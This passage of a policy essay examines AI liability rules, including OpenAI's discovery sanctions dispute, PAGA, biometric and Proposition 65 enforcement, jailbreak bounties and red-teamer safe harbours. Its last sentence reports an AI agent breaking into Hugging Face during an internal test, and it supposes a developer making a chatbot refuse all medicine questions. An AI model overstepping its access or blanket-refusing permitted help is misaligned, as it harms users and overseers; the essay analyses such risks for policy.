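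A company that already expects to lose more in lawsuits than it owns may become less careful. Ramakrishnan describes how it could gamble on a risky product that might earn enough to save it, since another judgment would cost it nothing more. For an AI developer, that could mean releasing more powerful systems sooner.

### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

On 9 July 2026 The New York Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court in New York to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Their motion mainly accuses OpenAI of concealing tools that could search its data for the publishers' articles and of deleting conversations it had a duty to keep.

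In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 an employee, Vincent Monaco, swore that it also had no way to search a large set of chat logs for specific content, and that building one would be expensive. As a result, the publishers spent months negotiating over searches and samples.

Monaco testified again in April 2026. Judge Ona Wang had ordered the second session after finding that he was poorly prepared for the first and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed it. According to the News Plaintiffs, he now admitted that OpenAI had compiled sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations, the larger by June 2023, and had tools to remove personal details and search the results.

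The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look, because a company might be able to search 88 million selected conversations but not the billions in its archives. OpenAI told the court that it could not search "all its outputs" and that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different question. The publishers call this a word game. Their best evidence is an exchange from June 2025, in which they asked whether OpenAI had used one of the datasets to study regurgitation. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the belief behind the publishers' request for the data "was mistaken", and did not mention the searches that Monaco later described.

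The deletions are harder to judge, because companies have good reasons to delete private conversations. OpenAI kept searchable logs for 30 days, then deleted them or compressed them for storage. The publishers say it compressed tens of billions of conversations after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable. They also say it deleted billions more, including conversations that users had asked it to erase.

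Wang at first declined to order OpenAI to preserve all user conversations, but on 13 May 2025 she ordered it to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and three days later she restated the order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to fight any demand that compromised users' privacy. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order, and that Monaco testified that the company had considered complying but had not done so.

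When OpenAI finally produced the sample of 20 million conversations in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a clearer version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. She had written earlier that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the sample or never intended to produce it, and that neither explanation reflected well on the company.

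OpenAI denies misconduct. In its August reply, it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (quoted in *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, MLex, 2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the motion relies on routine practices and mischaracterised events.

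The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They also want the jury to hear about the deletions and OpenAI to pay their legal costs. If the court grants the finding about regurgitation, OpenAI will no longer be able to use the low measured rates in its defence. The finding might also be untrue, since both sides' experts found very little copying in the conversations that survived.

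A federal judge may tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable to a company only if the judge finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data. Without such intent, the judge may only repair the damage to the other side's case. Wang's criticisms of the redactions and the deposition do not establish that OpenAI deleted conversations to keep them from its opponents.

The motion was still pending in September. Bloomberg Law reported in March that Wang was putting off a decision on an earlier sanctions request. Stein has since given the publishers until 25 November to seek judgment on their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, with the last brief due on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

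A company's duty to keep evidence begins only when it should expect a lawsuit. A developer that adopts a policy of deleting chats after a few days, before anyone complains, will usually face no penalty for what it deletes. The policy protects users' privacy, but people harmed later may have no record to support their claims.

### When a testing record helps the defence

A company accused of negligence can use its tests to show that it took reasonable care. In the Raine case, OpenAI's answer to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, described "thorough testing" of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health, and cited a published scorecard as evidence that the model had passed. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A detailed record would help whichever side is right about how careful the tests were.

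Ramakrishnan argues that the liability rule affects who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell executives that good testing may save the company from ruin after a disaster. Under strict liability, the company owes the same compensation however carefully it tested, so the lawyer has a weaker argument for testing. Companies still have reason to fear keeping records under strict liability, because evidence that they knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages.

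Weil doubts that negligence law will penalize companies for failing to test their AI models. A plaintiff has to show that proper testing would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible because the models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when a company has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, a developer that skips suicide-related tests will have trouble arguing that nobody can know what the tests would have shown.

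Some courts let plaintiffs use safety improvements that a company made after someone was hurt as evidence against it. Federal courts do not allow such evidence to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not cover strict liability claims over defective products. The plaintiffs in San Francisco may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible. Despite this risk, OpenAI released the controls within five weeks of the Raines' suit rather than waiting for the trials to finish.

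## Rules that keep the search for faults and limit abuse

Lawmakers can discourage weak lawsuits by changing who may sue, when, and for how much, but each of these rules also makes some useful searches for faults less profitable.

| Rule | What it filters out | What it costs in coverage | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency screening before suit | Claims with no facts behind them | Faults the agency has no staff or no wish to pursue | Fraud suits, California wage suits |
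| Notice with time to fix | Suits over faults a company would fix if told | Searches that stop paying because a repair ends the claim | California wage suits |
| Disclosure of all prompts and failed attempts | Rare outputs presented as routine | Testers who won't reveal their methods | Apparently nowhere; *Tremblay* rejected most of it |
| Damages scaled to the ordinary-use rate | Faults that only testers see | Rare faults with disastrous results | Apparently nowhere for AI |
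| Cap on repeated violations | Enormous claims over one repeated breach | Breaches too small to pay for a lawyer | Illinois biometric suits |
| Loser pays both sides' fees | Weak claims | Injured people who can't risk the bill | England, with exceptions |

### California's wage suits

California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) lets employees sue employers for penalties that otherwise only the state could collect. Like relators in fraud suits, they act for the government and must notify it before suing. Their notice goes to the state labour agency and the employer, and gives the "facts and theories" behind the claim. For wage claims, the agency then has 65 days to announce its own investigation. If it doesn't, the employee can usually sue.

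This gives the agency a chance to screen every case, but *It’s supposed to be easy to make your boss pay up* (Kuang, 2026) describes an understaffed agency with a backlog of uninvestigated claims. The notices are also hard to tell apart. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) reports that the agency received 8,846 notices in the year to June 2025, and that five law firms sent 24% of them. Many of the notices repeated the same template. One firm sent 222 notices but reported only five lawsuits. The agency suspects such firms of using notices to get quick settlements and fees, though some may have failed to report their suits.

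Asking for facts removed some claims. When the agency told lawyers to correct 178 deficient notices, they abandoned 44 (about 25%). The agency had picked notices with obvious defects, so the share abandoned would probably be lower among all notices.

In 2024 the legislature changed the law so that employees can generally sue only over violations they personally suffered. It also limited penalties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts PAGA Reform; November Repeal Initiative To Come Off Ballot* (2024) describes. An employer that took "all reasonable steps" to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15% of the penalty sought, and one that takes them within 60 days afterward pays at most 30%. On a $10 million claim, acting before the notice would lower the maximum from $3 million to $1.5 million. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to test before anyone complains,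 which could offset their fear of creating damaging records.

Employers with fewer than 100 workers can also propose a repair to the agency and avoid a suit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2288 (Kalra)* (2024) explains that a full repair includes up to three years of unpaid wages, interest and the employee's reasonable legal fees. Paying the fees avoids the problem Bagenstos found in disability-access suits, where a lawyer who warned the owner first could receive no fee.

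The reform does not appear to have driven many plaintiffs away. Ankura's *The 2025 to 2026 PAGA Trend Update* counts 9,437 notices in the year before the reform, 8,971 in the year after and 8,762 in the year after that. This fall of about 7% overstates the reform's effect, because lawyers rushed to file before the new rules began. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #10* reports a rise from 7,464 notices in 2023 to a record of about 9,981 in 2025. The counts may differ partly because Duane Morris uses calendar years and Ankura counts distinct cases.

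The reform may still have improved employers' behavior. CalChamber's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) says that four law firms representing employers saw faster settlements and much more work to fix problems early. These firms have an interest in calling the reform a success, and Ankura found no change in settlement values in a random sample.

PAGA also has a weakness that would matter for AI. Several employees can sue over the same violations, and a court-approved settlement with one can end the others' claims. An employer can therefore settle with whoever accepts the least, which lawyers call a reverse auction. Garoupa and Klerman expected private deals to be pointless when many enforcers know of an offence, but this is true only if a deal with one leaves the others free to sue.

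In 2026 the agency proposed its first regulations under the law. California Workplace Law Blog's *LWDA Reworks Proposed PAGA Regulations* (2026) reports that the August version would give extra scrutiny to lawyers who send at least 100 notices a year and firms that send at least 200. A lawyer who sends three deficient notices within a year and continues after a warning would face further restrictions. The rule on deficient notices seems better aimed, because a high volume can mean either careless claims or widespread violations.

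### Illinois's limit on biometric damages

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In February 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation.

Foley & Lardner's *BIPA Alert Seventh Circuit Ruling Applies BIPA Amendments Retroactively* (2026) gives the example of an employee who scans in or out four times a day, five days a week. Over 50 weeks, those 1,000 scans would be worth $1 million to $5 million in damages. In August 2024 the Illinois legislature limited damages to one recovery per person for repeated collection by the same method, which cuts the claim to between $1,000 and $5,000. A federal appeals court later applied the limit to suits already pending,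 according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

The number of suits fell sharply in 2025. *DMCAR Trend #4*, by Maatman and Riley, counts 362 in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. Settlements fell from more than $206 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025, according to Legal Newsline.

The cap probably explains much of the fall, but not all of it. The 2025 figure is far below the 2022 figure, from before the court approved damages for every scan. Lawyers quoted in Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also pointed to other causes. After years of suits, for example, more companies may have started asking for consent, though the filing counts don't measure this.

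Many of the lawyers began suing under other laws. Maatman and Riley describe thousands of claims over website tracking, many under a 1967 California wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Lawyers send template letters to companies whose websites use tracking code and try to settle before filing anything. A cap in one statute can therefore shift the search for faults to other statutes without making it more useful.

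For AI, such a cap would matter most when the same omission is repeated many times. Suppose a companion chatbot fails to show a teenager 400 of the reminders that California's SB 243 requires every three hours, all within a year. If a court counted each omission, the minimum damages would be $400,000, compared with $1,000 under a per-person cap. But a cap would change nothing in the earlier example of voice recordings stored without consent, where damages were already $1,000 per user and nineteen firms still searched for the same breach.

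### Certificates of merit under Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 comes closest to paying testers. The law, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue in the public interest without having suffered an injury, so a private enforcer can buy a product, send it to a laboratory and sue based on the result. Keller and Heckman's *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims* puts the penalties at up to $2,500 per day per violation, plus legal fees. The enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalties, and the state gets the rest.

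The enforcer must give the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if a prosecutor takes over the case. For claims of missing warnings, the enforcer must also attach a certificate of merit, a statement that a qualified expert has reviewed the evidence and that the case is reasonable. The enforcer sends the evidence to the attorney general in confidence.

The certificate has not kept the number of claims low. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,600 notices in roughly the first half of the year. But this total doesn't show how many there would have been without the certificate, which the state introduced in the early 2000s, because the list of chemicals and the number of enforcers have also changed since then.

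The certificate filters out claims without laboratory evidence, but not claims over minor violations. Bisphenol S, a chemical in receipt paper, became subject to penalties at the end of 2024. According to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026), bisphenol S accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, and two enforcers sued hundreds of companies over it. Receipts are easy to collect and test, just as missing image descriptions are easy to find on websites.

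Notice to the attorney general doesn't guarantee effective screening either. Greenberg Traurig reports more than 100 private lawsuits over DEA, an ingredient in cosmetics. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to a judgment for an industry group that had challenged the required DEA cancer warnings as a violation of free speech.

The confidential file is the most useful part of this system for AI. In *Tremblay*, the judge protected failed prompts because they would reveal the lawyers' thinking to their opponent. If testers gave the full record to a public official, the official could check whether they had picked one success out of 5,000 attempts, and the lawyers' strategy would stay private. A dishonest tester could still hide failed attempts by running them on another account.

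### Pricing a fault by how often users meet it

A court could remove much of the reward for unusual prompting by basing damages on the ordinary-use rate. Let *h* be the average harm from one faulty answer, *r* the ordinary-use rate and *N* the number of conversations. The developer would pay

*h* × *r* × *N*.

In the warfarin example, suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a hospital stay costing $100,000, so *h* is $100. At 4.5 wrong answers per million conversations and 100 million conversations a day, the developer would owe about $16.4 million for a year. If the true rate were 0.01 per million, it would owe $36,500. A plaintiff could no longer win a large sum over a rare fault by prompting for it thousands of times.

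The developer has the logs needed to measure *r* and would benefit from deleting them unless the court then accepted the plaintiff's reasonable estimate. The formula also works badly for the water-supply fault. If one person in several years asks for sabotage advice and uses it, *r* is almost zero and *h* might be billions of dollars. Nobody could estimate their product reliably, so this kind of fault needs a different payment.

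A loser-pays rule would defeat the groundless suit in Shavell's example, where the defendant paid 25 to avoid spending 30 on a defence. The defendant could fight the suit and recover the 30, while the plaintiff would lose that 30 plus the 10 spent on filing.

The same rule frightens people with serious but uncertain claims. Suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 and each side would spend $80,000. The family's expected gain is $120,000 if each side pays its own lawyers and $104,000 if the loser pays for both. These are similar, but when the loser pays, the family has a 60% chance of losing $160,000. England, where the loser ordinarily pays, has generally protected injury claimants from paying the defendant's costs since 2013, unless a court finds them fundamentally dishonest. That exception would suit AI cases because it would penalise someone who edits a chatbot's answer without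 threatening someone who honestly fails to prove what caused an injury.

### Bounties and protection for testers

Some bug bounties pay for finding the kind of fault that private lawsuits miss. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works on a whole set of dangerous questions.

The reward may be too small to justify a difficult search, though. In the earlier example, a law firm had a 5% chance of finding the water-supply fault by spending $100,000. With a $25,000 reward, the expected return on that search is only $1,250. If the reward were $3 million and each successful firm had an equal chance of collecting it, 18 firms would search, and there would be a 60% chance that at least one found the fault. If the other nineteen firms still looked for the consent breach, coverage would rise from 1% to about 61%.

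Many security researchers follow coordinated disclosure with or without a bounty. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company confirms and repairs it, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. Unlike a confidential settlement, publication lets competitors check their own products. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' AI models, so the finder should warn all of them before publishing and may have to wait for the slowest company's repair.

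Companies have been more willing to pay for reports of security flaws than for reports of other harmful behaviour. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed that Congress expand a Defense Department bounty programme for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security. They expected even small rewards to attract many researchers. That is plausible for academics, who also gain publications, but less so for a law firm comparing the reward with a $2 million fee.

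*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies make two commitments to protect testers who break their terms of service. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher follows the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would keep the company from suspending the researcher's account, for example by letting universities or nonprofits approve accounts. According to the proposal, fear of reprisals can push researchers toward less sensitive faults, so the current terms may narrow the search even when companies don't enforce them.

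Klyman and his co-authors report that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government required it. They go too far in arguing that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. A published jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves, though reporting it privately before publication reduces that risk.

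A law firm looking for a case might not qualify for the safe harbour. The proposal adapts a Justice Department definition of good faith, which requires researchers to use their findings primarily to promote security or safety. The paralegal who tested the warfarin answers wanted to find a client. If she reported the fault promptly, patients would benefit as much as they would from an academic's report, so a rule based on what testers do with their findings would work better than one based on their motives.

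*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a safe harbour, but only for testers and auditors who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. It mainly proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies' confidential records and internal systems. Auditors could find faults that bounty hunters and plaintiffs could not see, but they would examine only what their contract or the law required.

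### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed fine-insured bounties, which combine fines, compulsory insurance and private detection. In an AI version, the law would set a fine for a dangerous act, such as training a prohibited model, whether or not it harmed anyone. Every developer would need an insurer willing to pay its fines. The insurer could charge careless developers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. A bounty hunter who proved a violation in court would receive a reward.

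Fines paid by insurers address two of the gaps in ordinary lawsuits. They don't require a victim, and a developer with few assets still pays through its premium. As Shavell's condition requires, insurers must still be able to observe how careful the developer is. They must also be able to afford the fine, so it can't equal the full harm of a catastrophe.

Collusion is the most serious objection. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a bounty hunter discovers a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, so the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent. Polinsky's model predicts this kind of private deal when the bounty is below the fine.

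Having more bounty hunters would make it harder to buy their silence, unless only one of them could get the evidence. Paying three hunters $15 million each would cost $45 million, but paying a fourth would bring the total to $60 million, more than the fine. Making the bounty equal to the fine would remove the incentive for a deal, but it would also bring back the excessive searching that Landes and Posner predicted.

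False accusation is the other main risk. Extinction Bounties argues that paying hunters only after a conviction discourages baseless claims. But Prenda Law made its money from people who settled before any court had examined the evidence, so the rule would also have to prevent private settlements. Insurers would help because they could afford to fight false claims and would want a reputation for doing so. A hunter could still try to create a real violation, for example by paying an employee to start a prohibited training run. Nobody appears to have tested the full scheme on AI developers.

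### The dispute over private rights of action

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue against letting private lawyers enforce AI regulations. They argue that lawyers who can collect penalties without proving harm will pursue technical violations. They cite the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. Government officials, by contrast, can let a company correct its model instead of fining it.

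Goldberg and Hansen's position would still allow lawsuits by people who have suffered injuries, including suits like those of Garcia and the Raines, but it would stop those brought by disability-access testers and probably those over a missed chatbot reminder that hurt nobody. The biometric and file-sharing suits support their concern about damages unrelated to harm. But their alternative depends on agencies having enough staff, and the backlog at California's labour agency shows how it can fail.

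Supporters of broader liability worry more about harms that nobody pays for. Weil would add punitive damages for catastrophic risk, while Ramakrishnan would relax some negligence rules and have outside experts check developers' precautions. Neither proposal relies on fixed sums for technical violations, so someone could consistently support wider liability for serious harm and oppose statutory damages for a missing notice.

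In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would receive protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Joining would be voluntary, and several certifiers would compete, so they could use different methods of checking safety.

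The Supreme Court set a partial precedent in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law injury claims over the device's safety. But a government agency approves medical devices, whereas Ball's certifiers would compete for business from the companies they inspect. A lenient certifier could attract more customers, so his plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete.

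The plan's effect would also depend on what counts as "misuse". A customer who uses a model to attack a power station clearly misuses it. OpenAI has also applied the word to Adam Raine's conversations about suicide, so a broad definition could protect developers from many of the families' suits. The plan would not protect them from claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes, and the states could continue most of their deception claims.

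Congress could settle some of these disputes by overriding state law with federal law, which is called preemption. Two bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

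In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to halt state regulation of AI. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and at least eleven states have since sued OpenAI.

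The effect of any preemption law on private suits would depend on its wording. A law that overrode only state statutes written for AI would end the private right of action in SB 243 but leave the negligence and design claims in San Francisco. A law that also overrode injury law made by judges could end those claims too.

### A rule set for the warfarin fault

Suppose a state combines several of these rules for dangerous medical answers.

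1. Testers register with a state office, which keeps a confidential record of their prompts and answers. Developers may not close registered accounts for testing.
2. A tester reports a fault to the office and the developer at the same time, with a $500 deposit. The tester gets the deposit back if the office can reproduce the fault.
3. The developer has 30 days to repair it. The office checks the repair with secret variations of the prompt, and also asks harmless questions about medicines.
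4. The first tester to report a confirmed fault receives $20,000 from the developer, even if the developer repairs it at once.
5. If the repair fails, the tester can sue for $100 per wrong answer in ordinary use after the deadline, and keeps 20%. The developer must provide the logs. If it has deleted them, the court uses the tester's reasonable estimate.
6. Injured patients can still bring their own claims.

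The paralegal's firm spends $3,000 on a search with a 25% chance of success. Success earns a $20,000 fee, so the expected fee is $5,000 and the firm runs the search without needing an injured client. If the developer does nothing after the deadline, the 450 daily wrong answers cost it $45,000 a day, so five days of delay cost more than a $200,000 repair.

A cynical plaintiff might use AI to send 1,000 careless reports. If only 20 hold up, the plaintiff earns $400,000 in fees but loses $490,000 in deposits. If 50 hold up, the plaintiff makes $525,000 before its own costs, but it has found 50 real faults. Splitting one fault into ten reports gains nothing if the office treats faults with the same repair as one. Hiding failed prompts on another account gains little when the developer has kept its logs, because damages depend on what ordinary users receive. Waiting for a patient to fall ill could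 still lead to a larger injury claim, but the plaintiff might lose the $20,000 fee to a rival.

Before reporting the fault, the plaintiff could also offer to keep it secret in return for money. The developer would otherwise pay $220,000 for the repair and the fee, so a secret payment of $50,000 would suit both sides. But if nine other firms are searching and each has a 25% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one finds the fault, so the developer would probably have to pay for the repair anyway.

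A cynical developer might change only the answer to the reported prompt, but the secret variations should reveal that. If it made the chatbot refuse every question about medicines, the chatbot would fail the check with harmless questions. The developer could repair the fault and let it return in the next version, so the office would have to repeat the check after each major update. The developer could also arrange for a friendly tester to report first and then settle for almost nothing, as in a reverse auction. A settlement should therefore not stop other testers from suing while the fault remains.

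The developer's best remaining tactic would be to dispute what counts as dangerous. Doctors agree about warfarin and ibuprofen but disagree about many other treatments, and the office would need its own experts to decide. The rules would also do little about the water-supply fault, which falls outside medical advice. Even if the state added it, $20,000 would be too little to pay for the search. A separate fund could offer the $3 million reward, but outsiders can test only systems they can reach. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in an internal OpenAI test, where no registered tester would have had an account.
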